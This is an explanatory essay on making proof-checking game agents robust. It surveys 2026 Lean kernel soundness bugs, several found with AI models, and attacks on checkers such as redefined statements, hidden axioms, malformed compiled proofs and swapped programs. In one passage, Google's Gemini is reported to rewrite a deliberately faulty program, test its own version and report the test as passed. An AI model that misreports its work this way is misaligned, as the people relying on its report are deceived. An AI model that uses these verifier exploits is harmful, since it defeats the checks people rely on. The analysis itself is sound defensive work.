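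*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian on the forum Tildes, contains extracts from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. The flaw was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees, so that "tree" appears inside "list" in its own declaration. The kernel simplifies the declaration by replacing "list of trees" with an auxiliary type.

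The bug involved phantom parameters, which a type takes as arguments but never uses in its constructors. The kernel did not type-check them before the replacement, which dropped them from the auxiliary type, so it could approve a declaration containing an expression that made no sense. This broke the LangSec rule "Full Recognition Before Processing!", because the kernel rewrote its input before checking all of it.

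The vulnerability record, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), describes a second gap. A projection is an expression that takes one field out of a structure, and the kernel did not verify that the structure named in a projection was the one the value belonged to. An attacker could put a mismatched projection in the unchecked position, treat a value of one type as a value of another, and so derive False.

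Brossard's advisory also lists a hash collision as one of the root causes, in which the attacker pads two expressions until the kernel's short fingerprints of them match. VulnCheck treats the collision as a way around the kernel's cache rather than the cause. VulnCheck's account fits de Moura's fix better, since the fix makes the kernel type-check the arguments it used to skip.

Nanoda did check those arguments, but it accepted the Collatz proof because an unrelated bug left the type name in a projection unverified. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and the fix was about a week old when Gopinathan filed his report, so only out-of-date versions of nanoda accepted the proof. The part of the proof that the official kernel never inspected contained exactly the kind of expression that the old nanoda let through. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model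 had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code, which lacked the check.

Ordinary Lean users would never have run into the problem. When someone declares a type in the normal way, Lean's frontend (the part that translates what users write into the kernel's language) checks the arguments and catches the error. Reaching the flaw requires a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean and sends declarations straight to the kernel. The frontend's check offers little protection in a program game, because the opponent's author decides what to send to the kernel.

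A different bug, fixed a few days earlier, did depend on running such code next to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* credits Patrick Hulin with finding it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OSV's *CVE-2026-72711* traces it to opaque declarations, whose contents other proofs can't unfold. The kernel didn't check that these contents referred only to existing variables, and an old cache entry could cause it to accept a variable that no longer existed. The release notes play down the bug because a malicious program running in the kernel's own process already has more direct ways to get a false proof accepted.

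The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* separates bugs that need malicious code in the same process from bugs that survive when a user exports the proof as plain data. CertificateBot can avoid the first kind by accepting only exported proofs. The Collatz bug is of the second kind, and it even got past comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted people.

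### An equality test that depended on its history

The kernel tests so many pairs of expressions for equality that it stores the results. Until August 2026 it stored them in a union-find structure, which groups expressions. If the kernel had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it put all three in one group, and would then report a equal to c without testing that pair.

This shortcut is harmless for real equality. But the kernel's test is incomplete. It sometimes rejects expressions that are equal, though it never accepts ones that are different. It could therefore accept a and b as equal, and b and c, but reject a and c. With the union-find structure, the kernel rejected a and c if it tested them first and accepted them if it had already tested the other two pairs.

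The extra "yes" was in a sense correct, but the inconsistency made it dangerous. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* explains that a crafted input used the inconsistency to build a recursor whose type did not match its computation rule, and derived False from the mismatch. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found this bug, #14806, with the company's internal models and reported it. An OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits, both of which Nanoda rejected.

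The developers replaced the union-find structure with a plain cache that stores one result per pair, so the outcome again depends only on the two expressions. The exploit had also relied on the kernel installing the recursors it generated without checking them, on the assumption that they were correct. The kernel now type-checks each recursor and confirms that each computation rule produces a result of the expected type. This catches, for example, a recursor whose type includes an induction hypothesis that its rule never supplies.

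### When "don't know" counted as "no"

Selsam also reported #14807, which concerns Lean's distinction between propositions and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a principle called proof irrelevance. For example, you can prove "there is a natural number" with 0 or with 1, and the two proofs count as equal. If you could then extract the number from a proof, equal proofs would have to give equal numbers, and 0 would equal 1. So the kernel has to stop people from extracting data from proofs.

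To block the extraction of data where proof irrelevance forbids it, Lean's kernel must determine which expressions are propositions. A function called `is_prop` computed an expression's type as far as it could and checked whether the result was Lean's type of propositions. On some inputs, the computation got stuck before reaching a recognizable answer, and the function returned "false", meaning "not a proposition", when it should have rejected the input as malformed. The kernel then skipped the check that blocks extraction, so a crafted input could extract the forbidden data.

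After the fix, a stuck computation raises an error. The developers then had to repair a second copy of the faulty test in another file, beside a comment that the code there should use `is_prop`.

Nanoda accepted this false proof too, although Bailey had written that checker separately and in a different language. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug.

### Faults below the logic

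A kernel can implement every rule correctly and still accept a false proof because of a bug in the software it runs on. Lean's runtime, the support code that manages memory for Lean programs, counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so an input that created enough references could make it overflow. The runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using, and an attacker who controlled what went into the freed memory could use this to make the kernel accept a proof of False.

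Triggering this bug, #14838, required a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. A signed 32-bit counter overflows at about 2.1 billion references, and that many 8-byte pointers take up about 17 GB, which is probably where the figure comes from. Selsam reported this bug as well. The runtime now never frees an object whose counter overflows. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were safe.

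Arithmetic was another weak point. Lean uses GMP, a common library, for calculations with large numbers, and versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can produce wrong results in rare cases. One wrong product is enough to prove False, because a proof can derive the right product by other means and compare the two. Lean's portable Linux releases used GMP 6.1.2, which came from an old set of packages chosen for compatibility. Change #14833 requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer, and a new limit on the size of numbers keeps the kernel within the range where people have used the library most. The release notes report no proof of False caused by GMP, and a checker with different arithmetic code would catch one.

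A proof checker can accept a false proof when a function's logical definition doesn't match its compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes such a case in Lean, which the security firm found while testing a new code-review method with GPT-5.6. Lean has a logical definition of its low-level string-slicing function for use in proofs, and separate compiled code that does the slicing, but the two gave different results on some inputs. Lean's optional proof method `native_decide` settles a claim by running compiled code, so the mismatch allowed a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct.

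Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault. The flaw resembles a parser differential, except that the two conflicting interpretations are of the same function rather than the same text. A proof that uses `native_decide` must assume an additional axiom, so a recognizer can guard against the flaw by rejecting every proof that relies on axioms beyond Lean's standard ones.

### Who found the bugs, and how quickly they went away

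| Bug | Found by | Fix | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #14484, opaque declarations | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | Released 22 July | Not reported | Not reported |
| #14576, nested types (Collatz) | Ramana Kumar with AI assistance; Kiran Gopinathan isolated it | Written within an hour of the report, released 28 July | Lacked this bug, but an old version accepted the proof through another | Had the same bug |
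| #14806, equality cache | Daniel Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | Released 21 August | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
| #14807, stuck term | Daniel Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | Released 21 August | Accepted the false proof | Believed not to have the bug |
| #14838, reference count | Daniel Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | Released 21 August | Not affected | Not reported |
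| #14833, GMP | Finder not named | Released 21 August | Depends on its arithmetic code | Depends on its arithmetic code |

The release notes date the fixes but not the reports, so the time from report to fix is public only for #14576. Sources disagree about when that fix reached a stable release. Brossard wrote on 2 August that no stable release contained it, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* announces a stable release with the fix five days earlier. VulnCheck also lists 4.32.2 as safe, so Brossard was probably mistaken.

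Even a patch released within an hour protects only the agents that install it. A program already submitted to a game may have to keep using the checker it came with. Anyone who saves old versions of Lean and reads the release notes can find known bugs to use against such a program.

The table leaves out several less prominent bugs. By a count of the release notes, Lean's developers shipped fixes for at least eight soundness bugs between 22 July and 21 August 2026. In 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues put the average for Coq (since renamed Rocq) at about one critical bug a year. Isabelle, an older proof assistant with a simpler logic, has also had soundness bugs, but a yearly figure is harder to find.

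In the summer of 2026, people were searching harder for soundness bugs in Lean, and with new tools; Lean had not suddenly become less reliable. Breitner writes that people had found very few such bugs for many years, and that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. The Collatz bug was not a recent mistake, since VulnCheck lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected.

The number of soundness bugs found in a prover is a poor guide to how many remain, which is what the author of a recognizer needs to know. If VulnCheck's list is right, the kernel already allowed a proof of False during the years when people found hardly any such bugs. Bug counts are also hard to compare between provers, because a prover that attracts more attention will have more of its bugs found. A commenter on Hacker News claimed that Lean has had more soundness bugs than any other prover because of its advanced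 features, which may be true, but the attention Lean gets could also raise its count.

### Smaller kernels or more of them

Lawrence Paulson, who co-created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case with *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He complained that Lean's kernel contains a great deal that other proof assistants keep outside theirs. He was careful not to gloat, and said that for all he knew someone would discover a monstrous new bug tomorrow.

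In *Why not just use Lean?*, Paulson (2026) favours an alternative that goes back to LCF, a proof assistant Robin Milner designed in the 1970s. Milner put the kernel inside an abstract data type, so the programming language allows only a few approved functions to create a value of type "theorem". Each function carries out one inference rule. Any theorem that exists must therefore have come from the rules, and the system doesn't need to keep its proof. Lean and Rocq keep proofs as large expressions, which Paulson considers unnecessary.

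Commenters on Hacker News contrasted Lean's kernel with that of HOL Light, a system in the LCF tradition. HOL Light's kernel is a single file of about 500 lines. It handles almost no computation beyond applying a function to an argument, and everything more elaborate happens outside it. Lean's kernel evaluates recursive functions directly, so it needs machinery for defining them and ensuring they terminate.

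The bugs of 2026 mostly support Paulson's view. Nested inductive types caused #14576, an optimization of a complicated equality test caused #14806, and the guard for proof irrelevance caused #14807. HOL Light's kernel has none of these features. But it still needs a compiler and a runtime, so a small kernel offers less protection against a fault like the reference-count overflow.

De Moura expects kernels to have bugs. "This is going to keep happening," he commented on the Collatz case, as Brossard quotes him. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, promised to pay for more hardening, more testing and more independent checkers. In his postmortem, de Moura argued that independent checking had held up, because the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. Brossard concluded instead that a second checker had not been enough. Both describe the event accurately. Whether a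 second checker helps depends on how hard it is to find a matching pair of bugs, and in July 2026 somebody using an AI model found one.

Checkers can also be less independent than they look. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types was copied, and nanoda shared #14807 without copying anything. But for each of the three kernel bugs from #14576 to #14807, at least one up-to-date alternative checker rejected the false proof or probably would have.

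Paulson's proposal is also hard to use in program games, because a theorem in an LCF system exists only inside the running program that derived it. An opponent could only send code that derives the theorem again, and the recognizer would have to run that code. The defence would then depend on the programming language to prevent hostile code from interfering with the approved functions. One Hacker News commenter pointed out that even Rust, a language known for its safety, has a hole in its type system that allows arbitrary memory access. CertificateBot is therefore safer with a proof it can read as data.

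A small kernel can also check proofs that require computation, if the opponent sends every elementary step. This list will be longer than a Lean proof that leaves the computing to the kernel, so an agent with a limited budget is more likely to run out before it finishes checking. A smaller kernel therefore lowers the risk of false acceptance but raises the risk of false rejection.

### Checkers that come with a proof

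Breitner thinks the real solution is to prove the checker correct. During a leave that began in July 2026, he wrote con-leche, a checker for Lean proofs with a formal proof of its own soundness. The Lean community has also expanded the Lean Kernel Arena, a collection that contained 36 checkers by December. It has conceded part of Paulson's point by starting to revise Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write, in a project called the Kernel Logic Renovation.

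The new checkers were soon tested on an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. At 17 million lines, it was far too long for anyone to read, so mathematicians had to rely on software to check it. This put them in much the same position as a recognizer given an opponent's proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules passed the official kernel, that nanoda and con-leche accepted the full exported proof, and that lean4lean accepted every compiled module. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

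A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the result. (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library.) The statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces in full, gives special weight to con-leche and another verified checker, con-ron. Both come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

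The words "relative to set theory" are necessary. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so every soundness proof for a checker has to assume something that logic can't prove. Few mathematicians would worry about assuming set theory.

Bugs in the compiler or runtime that a checker depends on are a more practical concern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes an attack on a version of the compression library zlib that had been formally verified in Lean. The attack used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks. It exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime that no theorem about zlib could have ruled out. A soundness proof for a checker leaves the same gap unless it also covers the compiler and the runtime.

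## From an accepted proof to a true claim about the opponent

Suppose CertificateBot had a perfectly sound kernel. A defector could still fool it, because "the kernel accepted this proof" does not mean "this opponent will cooperate with me". That step needs four further conditions:

- The theorem in the proof is the theorem CertificateBot needs.
- The proof uses no axioms beyond the standard ones.
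- The formal model of the programming language matches the interpreter that will run the opponent.
- The program described in the theorem is the program that plays.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Suppose CertificateBot looks through the opponent's proof file for a theorem that reads "this program cooperates with CertificateBot". The opponent's author can define "cooperates" earlier in the file to mean "returns C or D". The theorem is then valid and easy to prove, even if the program always defects.

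Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, shows the same trick with arithmetic. His example file makes Lean read the plus sign as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is true because 1 × 0 = 0. The file compiles, and Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. lean4checker, a tool that sends stored proofs through the kernel again, reports no errors because the proof is valid for the multiplication statement that the kernel checks. Rute proposes that the person who wants the theorem write the statement independently, and that a tool compare it with what the other party proved.

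An independent statement can still be too weak. "If the opponent halts, it returns C" is true of every program that runs forever, so CertificateBot would cooperate with such a program and, under the 2013 tournament's rules, get 0. The LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns of the same mistake in translations from Python to Lean, where a correctness proof may be almost useless because it assumes that the code terminates. A safer claim is that the opponent returns C within the time limit when its input is CertificateBot's source code.

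### Assumptions inside the proof

A Lean file can declare its own axioms. The opponent's author could declare "every program cooperates with CertificateBot" as an axiom and prove the theorem in one line. The kernel would accept this, since the theorem follows from the axioms.

Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, but it is part of the user interface, and code in the opponent's file can change what it prints. Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, also mentions a bug that made the command report no axioms for a proof that used some. CertificateBot should therefore collect the axioms from the proof itself and compare them with a short list of permitted ones.

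A list of forbidden axioms won't catch every false proof. Up to Lean 4.28, every proof that relied on running compiled code depended on the same axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. According to Lean's manual, later versions create a separate axiom for each such computation. Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depended on an extra axiom with a newly generated name, so a recognizer that banned only `Lean.trustCompiler` would have accepted it.

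An author can also hide an assumption in the theorem's hypotheses. For example, "for every number n that is both even and odd, this program cooperates" is true of any program, because no such n exists. Rute warned in the Zulip Chat Archive that contradictory variables placed before a theorem can have this effect. Such assumptions don't appear in the list of axioms, so CertificateBot has to catch them by comparing statements.

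*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that an AI may use the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, to prove that an object exists when the user wanted an algorithm for finding it. CertificateBot doesn't have this problem if its claim covers a fixed number of steps. If such a claim were false, Lean could prove it false by running the program for those steps, so a proof of the claim would mean the axioms are contradictory.

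### When the model and the interpreter disagree

To prove anything about a program, the prover needs a formal model of the programming language. Consider this opponent:

```
def Overflow(opponent_source):
    n = the largest 64-bit integer
    if n + 1 > n:
        return C
    return D
```

In a model with unlimited integers, n + 1 is always greater than n, so there is a short, valid proof that Overflow cooperates. But if the game's interpreter stores integers in 64 bits and wraps around when they get too big, n + 1 is a large negative number, and Overflow defects.

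Trail of Bits exploited a similar gap inside Lean to produce its false proof. The firm called the string-slicing function to get one byte at an extremely large position. The logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean's developers fixed the memory fault about three hours after the report, and the remaining mismatch between definition and code took five days. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss pointed out that Lean has hundreds of places where compiled code replaces a logical definition, and thought it very unlikely that all of them are correct.

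The verified compression library had both this kind of fault and a missing specification. Lean (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib into Lean and proved it correct. The main theorem was that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for any data under one gigabyte. (A later version lets the caller choose the limit.)

The fault in the runtime was an overflow much like the one in the example. As kirancodes explains, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the size of each byte array it allocates. For an array of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes for data that could be far larger.

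The missing specification was for the code that reads archive files, which had no theorems at all. This code did not check the size stated in a file's header, so a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The main theorem could not rule out this crash because it covers only data that the library itself has compressed. Similarly, a proof that an opponent cooperates with a copy of itself does not establish how that opponent will treat CertificateBot.

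More than 105 million test runs found no memory faults in the verified code. kirancodes compares this with an earlier study of CompCert, a verified C compiler. That study found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization passes. So the proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered, and an attacker would do better to look just outside those parts.

There are a few ways to narrow the gap. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes testing a network protocol written in Go against its formal model. Such testing catches many mismatches but can't rule out a rare one like Overflow. Players could also write their programs directly in Lean, as a commenter on the post suggested, so that mismatches could occur mainly in Lean's compiler. The organizer could also run the game with the formal model as its interpreter. That would probably be slow,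 but the proof and the game would then use the same rules.

### Proving one program and playing another

An opponent can attach a proof about a program that cooperates and then play one that defects. The Android "Master Key" attack used a similar substitution. An opponent can also submit a program that loads its strategy from a file when the game begins, so that its behaviour changes while its text stays the same. To prevent both attacks, CertificateBot must build the claim from the exact text that the organizer will run, and the rules must stop programs from reading any other input.

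A swap like this can happen without intent to deceive. The post describes asking an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported that the test had passed. A language model that writes proofs for an agent could make the same substitution, and the agent's owner would be surprised when the original program defected.

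Attackers can also try to swap the proof after it has entered the checking process. The maintainers of lean-eval, a benchmark for Lean proofs, considered a submission that leaves a process running in the background and overwrites the compiled proof before the checker reads it. They tried this attack in May 2026, and it failed because their sandbox let the submission start almost no other programs. (A sandbox is a restricted environment for running untrusted code.)

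### A proof file is also a program

A Lean source file can contain code that runs while Lean compiles the file. Voss notes that this code could alter the Lean installation so that it accepts certain proofs from then on. An agent that compiles its opponent's proof file therefore runs its opponent's code and faces the same dangers as a simulator.

Exploiting the kernel bug fixed in Lean 4.32.1 required this kind of access. The Lean Language Reference notes that the bug did not affect comparator, which keeps untrusted code out of the kernel's process. Its 4.33.0 release notes list six fixes for actual or possible soundness bugs, and comparator's design was enough to block four of those bugs.

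Compiled proofs are dangerous too, because Lean loads their files straight into memory and follows the pointers inside without checking them. Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, used a malformed object that Lean treated as a natural number. The kernel's arithmetic produced contradictory results for it, which let Hanson "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem using only standard axioms.

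Lean4checker wrongly accepted Hanson's proof, and so did *SafeVerify*, a community tool that compares a submission with a trusted statement. SafeVerify already banned the kind of unsafe definition Hanson had used, but it checked for such definitions only after a step that discarded them. Its developer moved the check ahead of that step.

SafeVerify checks proofs for TheoremMarketplace, a set of smart contracts that pay bounties for proofs. This is about as close as existing software comes to CertificateBot, since a program gives a stranger something valuable because a checker accepted the stranger's proof. Hanson thought his trick could in principle have claimed the bounties, but the site's developer was using play money because he wasn't confident the system was robust.

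Compiling is a much weaker test than passing one of these tools. Nehal Patel reported in the Zulip Chat Archive that 234 proofs by Claude Opus 4.5 compiled without gaps, but only 203 passed SafeVerify. The other 31 weren't necessarily attempts to cheat, since a strict tool may also reject honest work.

### How comparator checks a hostile proof

Henrik Böving of the Lean FRO designed comparator on the assumption that the submitted file may be "arbitrarily evil". It works as follows:

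1. The person who wants the theorem writes a challenge file containing the statement and a placeholder for the proof. The other party supplies a solution file with the same statement and a real proof.
2. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox.
3. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports the compiled results as text. Comparator reads this text and never loads the compiled files itself.
4. Comparator checks that the two exports contain the same statement and the same version of every definition the statement depends on. They have to match exactly, so equivalent wording is not enough.
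5. It collects the axioms in the proof and rejects any that are not on the permitted list.
6. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through nanoda as well.

Comparator rejected Hanson's proof because the export step, which writes the proof as text, turned the malformed object into an ordinary number, and the proof no longer worked. The table compares the available checks on the tricks described so far.

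| Trick | Listing axioms | lean4checker | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined addition | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Added axiom | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Theorem inserted without a kernel check | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Hanson's malformed number | Missed | Missed | Missed until January 2026 | Caught |

Böving told Rute that the central checks took only 176 lines of code. A full run on one recent proof, including a fresh check of the Mathlib library, took 20 seconds on a single processor core. That is fast enough for judging a competition, but it is twice the 2013 tournament's time limit for each program.

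The guarantee depends on assumptions that the tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, and Lean's manual spell out:

- The challenge file means what its author intended, and everything it imports is trustworthy, as are the build settings.
- Nobody has already compiled the solution or another hostile file on the same machine, because its code could have altered the challenge.
- The sandbox works, along with the operating system and hardware beneath it, and comparator is not running with special privileges.
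- Comparator's own code is correct.
- Lean's logic is sound, and at least one of the kernels in use is correct.

Other tools have started to rely on comparator. For example, *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, which marks students' homework, uses comparator to confirm grades instead of trusting a check that runs in the same process as the student's code.

### Giving an agent the same protection

An agent that receives proofs from opponents can follow the same design:

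```
def CarefulCertificateBot(opponent_source, proof_text):
    claim = "opponent_source returns C within the time limit
             against CarefulCertificateBot"
    if the theorem in proof_text is not exactly claim:
        return D
    if proof_text uses an axiom that is not permitted:
        return D
    if either of two kernels rejects proof_text:
        return D
    return C
```

The agent's author writes the claim and all its definitions in advance, including the model of the programming language. The opponent's source goes into the claim only as a string, so the opponent cannot redefine anything. The comparison of theorems also covers these definitions.

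The agent accepts only exported text, so it can skip comparator's build step and doesn't need a sandbox for compiling the proof. It still needs a parser for the export format, and the advice from language-theoretic security applies to that parser.

The proof has to arrive separately from the opponent's program, because an exported proof includes every definition in the claim, and one of these is the full text of the opponent's source. If the source also contained the exported proof, each text would have to be longer than the other, which is impossible.

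Letting opponents write in any programming language and supply their own formal model of it would be a mistake, because an opponent could define a language in which every program returns C. Comparator has a similar feature called a definition hole, where the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Lean's documentation gives the example of a challenge to determine whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true or false. A solver can fill in "the Riemann Hypothesis" as the answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself.

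Exact comparison makes false rejection more likely. If the agent's author updates a definition after an opponent has written its proof, the theorems no longer match. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Floris van Doorn warns of similar drift in Mathlib, where definitions sometimes change between versions. To avoid this, the author can publish the exact definitions and tool versions and keep them fixed. Lean-eval also fixes the version of every tool, so that nobody can change one without review, though a fixed version also keeps its bugs.

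If an agent wrongly rejects a valid proof, it defects against an opponent that will return C, so the agent gets 5 and the opponent gets 0. But the checkers are public, and a sensible player will test a proof before submitting it. A player who finds that one of the checkers rejects a valid proof will submit a defector instead, and both sides get 1 instead of 3.

### When two checkers have to agree

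Let p be the probability that an attacker knows a usable flaw in a given checker on the day of the game. If p = 0.01 for each of two checkers and their flaws are independent, the attacker knows a usable flaw in both with probability p² = 0.0001.

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's risk comes from a flaw they share. The shared flaw is available to the attacker with probability 0.001. Each checker also has separate flaws with probability r, where

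0.001 + 0.999r = 0.01,

which gives r ≈ 0.009. Both checkers then fail with probability

0.001 + 0.999r² ≈ 0.0011.

This is about eleven times the figure for independent flaws, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. Adding a third checker with the same flaw would barely lower it.

Kernels can share a flaw because of copied code, as when lean4lean inherited the Collatz bug, or because two programmers made the same mistake. Running the same kernel twice doesn't help much either. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* preserves a false proof based on a badly generated induction rule. When the affected kernels replayed the exported proof, they generated the same bad rule again, but kernels that constructed the rule differently rejected the proof.

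Checkers with no code in common can still become vulnerable at the same time. Suppose that in one month out of ten, new bug-finding tools give attackers a 10% chance of finding a flaw in each of two checkers, and no chance in other months. Each checker's average risk is still 0.01, but both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times the p² expected if their failures were independent. The summer of 2026, when AI models suddenly became good at finding kernel bugs, may have included a month or two of this kind.

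An attacker who has found a flaw in each checker still has to exploit both in one proof, which can be hard because a proof written to exploit one checker will usually contain something that the other rejects. It is easier when one flaw makes a checker skip part of its input, because the attacker can put the exploit for the other checker in the skipped part. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture worked this way. The Lean Language Reference advises users who handle malicious proofs to keep nanoda up to date as well. Attackers can also combine bugs within a single checker. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* contains a false proof that used a faulty equality cache to get past one check and a faulty test for propositions to get past another.

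A second checker also has a cost, because it may reject valid proofs. Suppose half of all opponents are attackers and the other half would cooperate if they could get a proof accepted. The second checker lowers the risk of false acceptance from 0.01 to 0.0001 if flaws are independent, and each false acceptance costs the agent 1 point. If the checker wrongly rejects a share f of honest proofs, each rejection costs 2 points. The second checker is worth having when

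0.0099 > 2f,

so it may reject at most about one honest proof in 200. (This treats the number of attackers as fixed, although a weaker checker would attract more of them.) Lean-eval leaves nanoda switched off until its developers fix its handling of strings. An agent whose claims contain the opponent's source as a string would want to look into that problem first.

A reviewer who reads the proof is a different kind of second check. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* notes that anyone who reviewed the false Collatz disproof, including Claude, could see that it was cheating. The commenter expects a false proof to survive both human and AI review within a year, but another participant disputes this. An agent could ask a language model to review proofs, but the opponent could then design its proofs to fool the model as well as the kernel.

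### Checkers that are themselves verified

A verified checker like con-leche reduces the risk of kernel bugs, but it doesn't protect against a badly written claim or a mismatched model of the programming language. It would accept a proof that the opponent "cooperates" even if the claim defined that as "returns C or D", because the proof would be valid.

Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a complete checker for Lean written in Lean itself, which makes it possible to prove theorems about the checker's code. But code written in a prover's language is not automatically verified, as the Collatz bug showed. In his subtitle, Carneiro presents the work as a step towards a formal theory of Lean, and in 2025 Rute was still encouraging people to help Carneiro complete the project.

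Using Lean to verify a Lean checker is also somewhat circular. If Lean's kernel has a soundness bug, it could accept a false proof that the new checker is sound. This is unlikely by accident, but a malicious author could exploit such a bug deliberately. An agent's owner may therefore want to confirm the result with a different prover.

MetaRocq, a similar project for Rocq, includes a type checker for the core of Rocq's logic, with a proof of correctness in Rocq. Because of Gödel's theorem, that proof also has to assume something, namely that every computation in the logic terminates. Users normally run the checker by translating it into OCaml, so they also have to trust an OCaml compiler.

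Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, has a correctness proof that covers more of the software below the logic, down to the machine code produced by the verified compiler CakeML. Its users still have to trust the processor, the operating system and the formal descriptions of the logic and the machine. Candle also can't read Lean proofs, so an agent that relied on it would have to turn away opponents who could prove their cooperation only in Lean.

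## Running the opponent and what can go wrong

A simulator needs no proof and no formal model of the programming language, and it treats two opponents that behave alike in the same way, however differently their authors wrote them. In outline:

```
def Simulator(opponent_source):
    program = load(opponent_source)
    environment = make_environment()
    answer = run(program, environment, input = my_source)
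    if answer == C:
        return C
    return D
```

The naive version of a program that runs its opponent never halts against its own copy. The result of the run is useful only if the opponent does the same thing in the real match, and a mistake in any line of the program can make the opponent's behavior differ between the two.

Many of the known mistakes come from the 2013 tournament, which Alex Mennen organized on the forum LessWrong. Entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Scheme's built-in function `eval` turns source code into a working program, so an entrant could simulate an opponent with little more than one call.

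### From loading the code to reading the answer

Loading an opponent's program can run some of its code before the simulator calls it. Under the 2013 rules, participants submitted a file containing a single function, which does nothing until another program calls it. A participant later suggested accepting any expression that evaluates to a function, because this makes quines easier to write. Under that rule, an opponent's code could start running as soon as a simulator loaded it, so the simulator would have to set up its timer and restrictions first.

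The environment defines every name in the opponent's code, including the names of basic functions. An entrant called nshepperd wrote a replacement for `eval` to use inside simulations. The real `eval` takes an optional argument that specifies which set of definitions to use, and the replacement did not handle it. The entry therefore crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that called `eval`. This mattered because nshepperd had designed the entry to get other simulators to cooperate, and simulators call `eval`.

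While looking into the crash, nshepperd noticed the more serious risk that a simulated program could alter the code of the program simulating it, perhaps forcing it to cooperate. At the interactive prompt of Racket, the version of Scheme that Mennen used, `eval` works by default with the prompt's own table of definitions, called a namespace. A simulated program could change that table, for example by redefining `if`. Nobody reported an entry that did this. Another entrant had tried to pass information from one simulation to the next through the seed of the random-number generator, but couldn't get it to work.

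Any such leak would let the opponent's program carry out a simple deception. It leaves a mark on its first run and returns C, and if it finds the mark on a later run, it returns D. To prevent this, a simulator has to build a new environment for each run, with its own definitions and random numbers, and keep only the answer.

It is hard to choose which program to run the opponent against. To avoid endless nesting, some participants in 2013 proposed a series of ranked programs. Rank 0 always cooperates, and rank n runs its opponent against rank n − 1 and copies the answer. Every program in the series halts, but none of them runs the opponent on the source code of the program it is actually playing. An opponent written to face rank 5 can therefore cooperate with rank 4 and defect against rank 5.

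Entrants in 2013 couldn't see each other's programs before the deadline, so a secret number gave some protection. That protection disappears in a program equilibrium, because a player considering deviating knows exactly which program the other player has submitted. Another participant proposed passing the simulator's complete source and ending the chain of simulations at random. Oesterheld later published this idea as εGroundedFairBot.

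A simulator can run its opponent correctly and still misread the answer. Under the 2013 rules, a program had to return the symbol C to cooperate, so the string "Cooperate" was invalid. A simulator that treats every answer except D as cooperation would cooperate with a program that returned the string, and score 0.

Random opponents are a more common problem, since one run is only a sample of what a random program might do. If a program defects 80% of the time, one simulation shows C in 20% of matches, and the program then defects in 80% of those, so the simulator falsely accepts it in 16% of matches.

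That is a nuisance for the simulator, but a poor way to exploit it. With ε = 0, an opponent of εGroundedFairBot that cooperates with probability q in each run has an expected payoff of 1 + 3q − q². For q = 0.2 this is 1.56, well below the 3 points it would get by always cooperating.

### The results of the 2013 tournament

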